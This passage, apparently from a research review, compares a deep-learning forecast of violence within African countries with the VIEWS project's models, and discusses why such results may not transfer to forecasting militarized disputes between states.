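All the neural networks in these dispute studies are small by current standards. No direct comparison of a deep network, a graph network or a language model with a logit on disputes between states appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Most machine-learning research on conflict does not forecast these disputes. In a bachelor's thesis, *Machine learning for humanitarian forecasting*, Gavrilă (2025) reviewed 32 studies and reports. Thirteen used the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data and ten used the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's event data, which record individual violent events. The Correlates of War list of disputes is not among the data sets that the review names.

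The closest recent guide is the deep network in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025), which forecasts violence within countries. Its input is a sequence of monthly maps divided into cells about 55 kilometres wide, and the value of each cell reflects the number of deaths there. The network scans each map for spatial patterns, retains information from earlier months and predicts the next map. It then uses that prediction as input for the following month, and repeats this until it has forecast 36 months. It forecasts both the probability and the scale of state-based violence (involving a government), non-state violence (between other armed groups) and one-sided violence (against civilians).

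The main comparison is with the 2020 models of VIEWS, a research project that forecasts political violence. The table shows results for Africa. A lower Brier score is better.

| Type of violence | Average precision: VIEWS / network | AUC: VIEWS / network | Brier score: VIEWS / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | 0.272 / 0.304 | 0.921 / 0.907 | 0.005 / 0.009 |
| Non-state | 0.047 / 0.134 | 0.894 / 0.929 | 0.002 / 0.004 |
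| One-sided | 0.138 / 0.162 | 0.900 / 0.884 | 0.003 / 0.007 |

The paper describes this as state-of-the-art performance across all tasks. That is true of average precision, which von der Maase optimized the network for. But VIEWS had the higher AUC for two of the three kinds of violence and the better Brier score for all three. For state-based violence, the network's Brier score was also worse than the 0.007 of a rule that forecasts no change from the last observed month. The training procedure is a likely cause. It gives extra weight to rare and difficult cases and starts with the most violent regions, which can push probabilities too high, as balanced training does.

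Both sides of this comparison used flexible models, and their inputs differed, so it does not fit the two-by-two design. VIEWS used data on protests, geography, economies and political institutions as well as past violence. The network used only past deaths, so its higher average precision cannot come from having more variables. But its input was the full sequence of maps, while VIEWS used summaries of past violence designed by researchers, such as the time since the last conflict. Running the VIEWS models on only these summaries would show how much the other data contributed.

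Von der Maase trained the network 12 times from different starting points and reported the version closest to the average rather than the best one. This is a good practice for studies of disputes to follow.

VIEWS has also run a competition to forecast the escalation of state-based violence in Africa. According to HCSS, a combination of the teams' models did better than any single entry. The no-change rule can be a strong baseline in this field, because places with fighting this month usually have fighting next month. For state-based violence in Africa, the rule's average precision was 0.13, about 26 times that of a random ordering.

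Such persistence is one reason why these results may not carry over to disputes between states. A model of violence within countries can score well by forecasting that a war will continue, but a model of dispute onset cannot. The deep network's average precision for state-based violence fell from about 0.6 at the start of the forecast period to below 0.25 at the end, which shows how much it depends on recent events. The usual dispute data record conditions once a year, so a model trained on them cannot use what happened last month.

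The outcomes also differ. The deep network forecasts deaths, but many militarized disputes involve only a threat or display of force and kill nobody. Earlier maps of violence may show no sign that a government is about to order a mobilization.

The deep network also has an advantage because its data are laid out on a map. Every cell has obvious neighbours, so the network can learn a pattern in one region and apply it in another. With pairs of countries, the researcher has to decide which pairs count as close. The France–Iraq pair, for example, has Iraq in common with Italy–Iraq and France in common with France–Algeria.

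Finally, the network learned from about 10 million monthly map cells, although many were at sea or always peaceful. Beck and colleagues trained on 21,047 dyad-years with 892 onsets. Switching to monthly data would not close this gap, because it multiplies the peaceful cases by about twelve but adds hardly any new disputes. Herlé's data had only 833 onsets in more than four million dyad-months.
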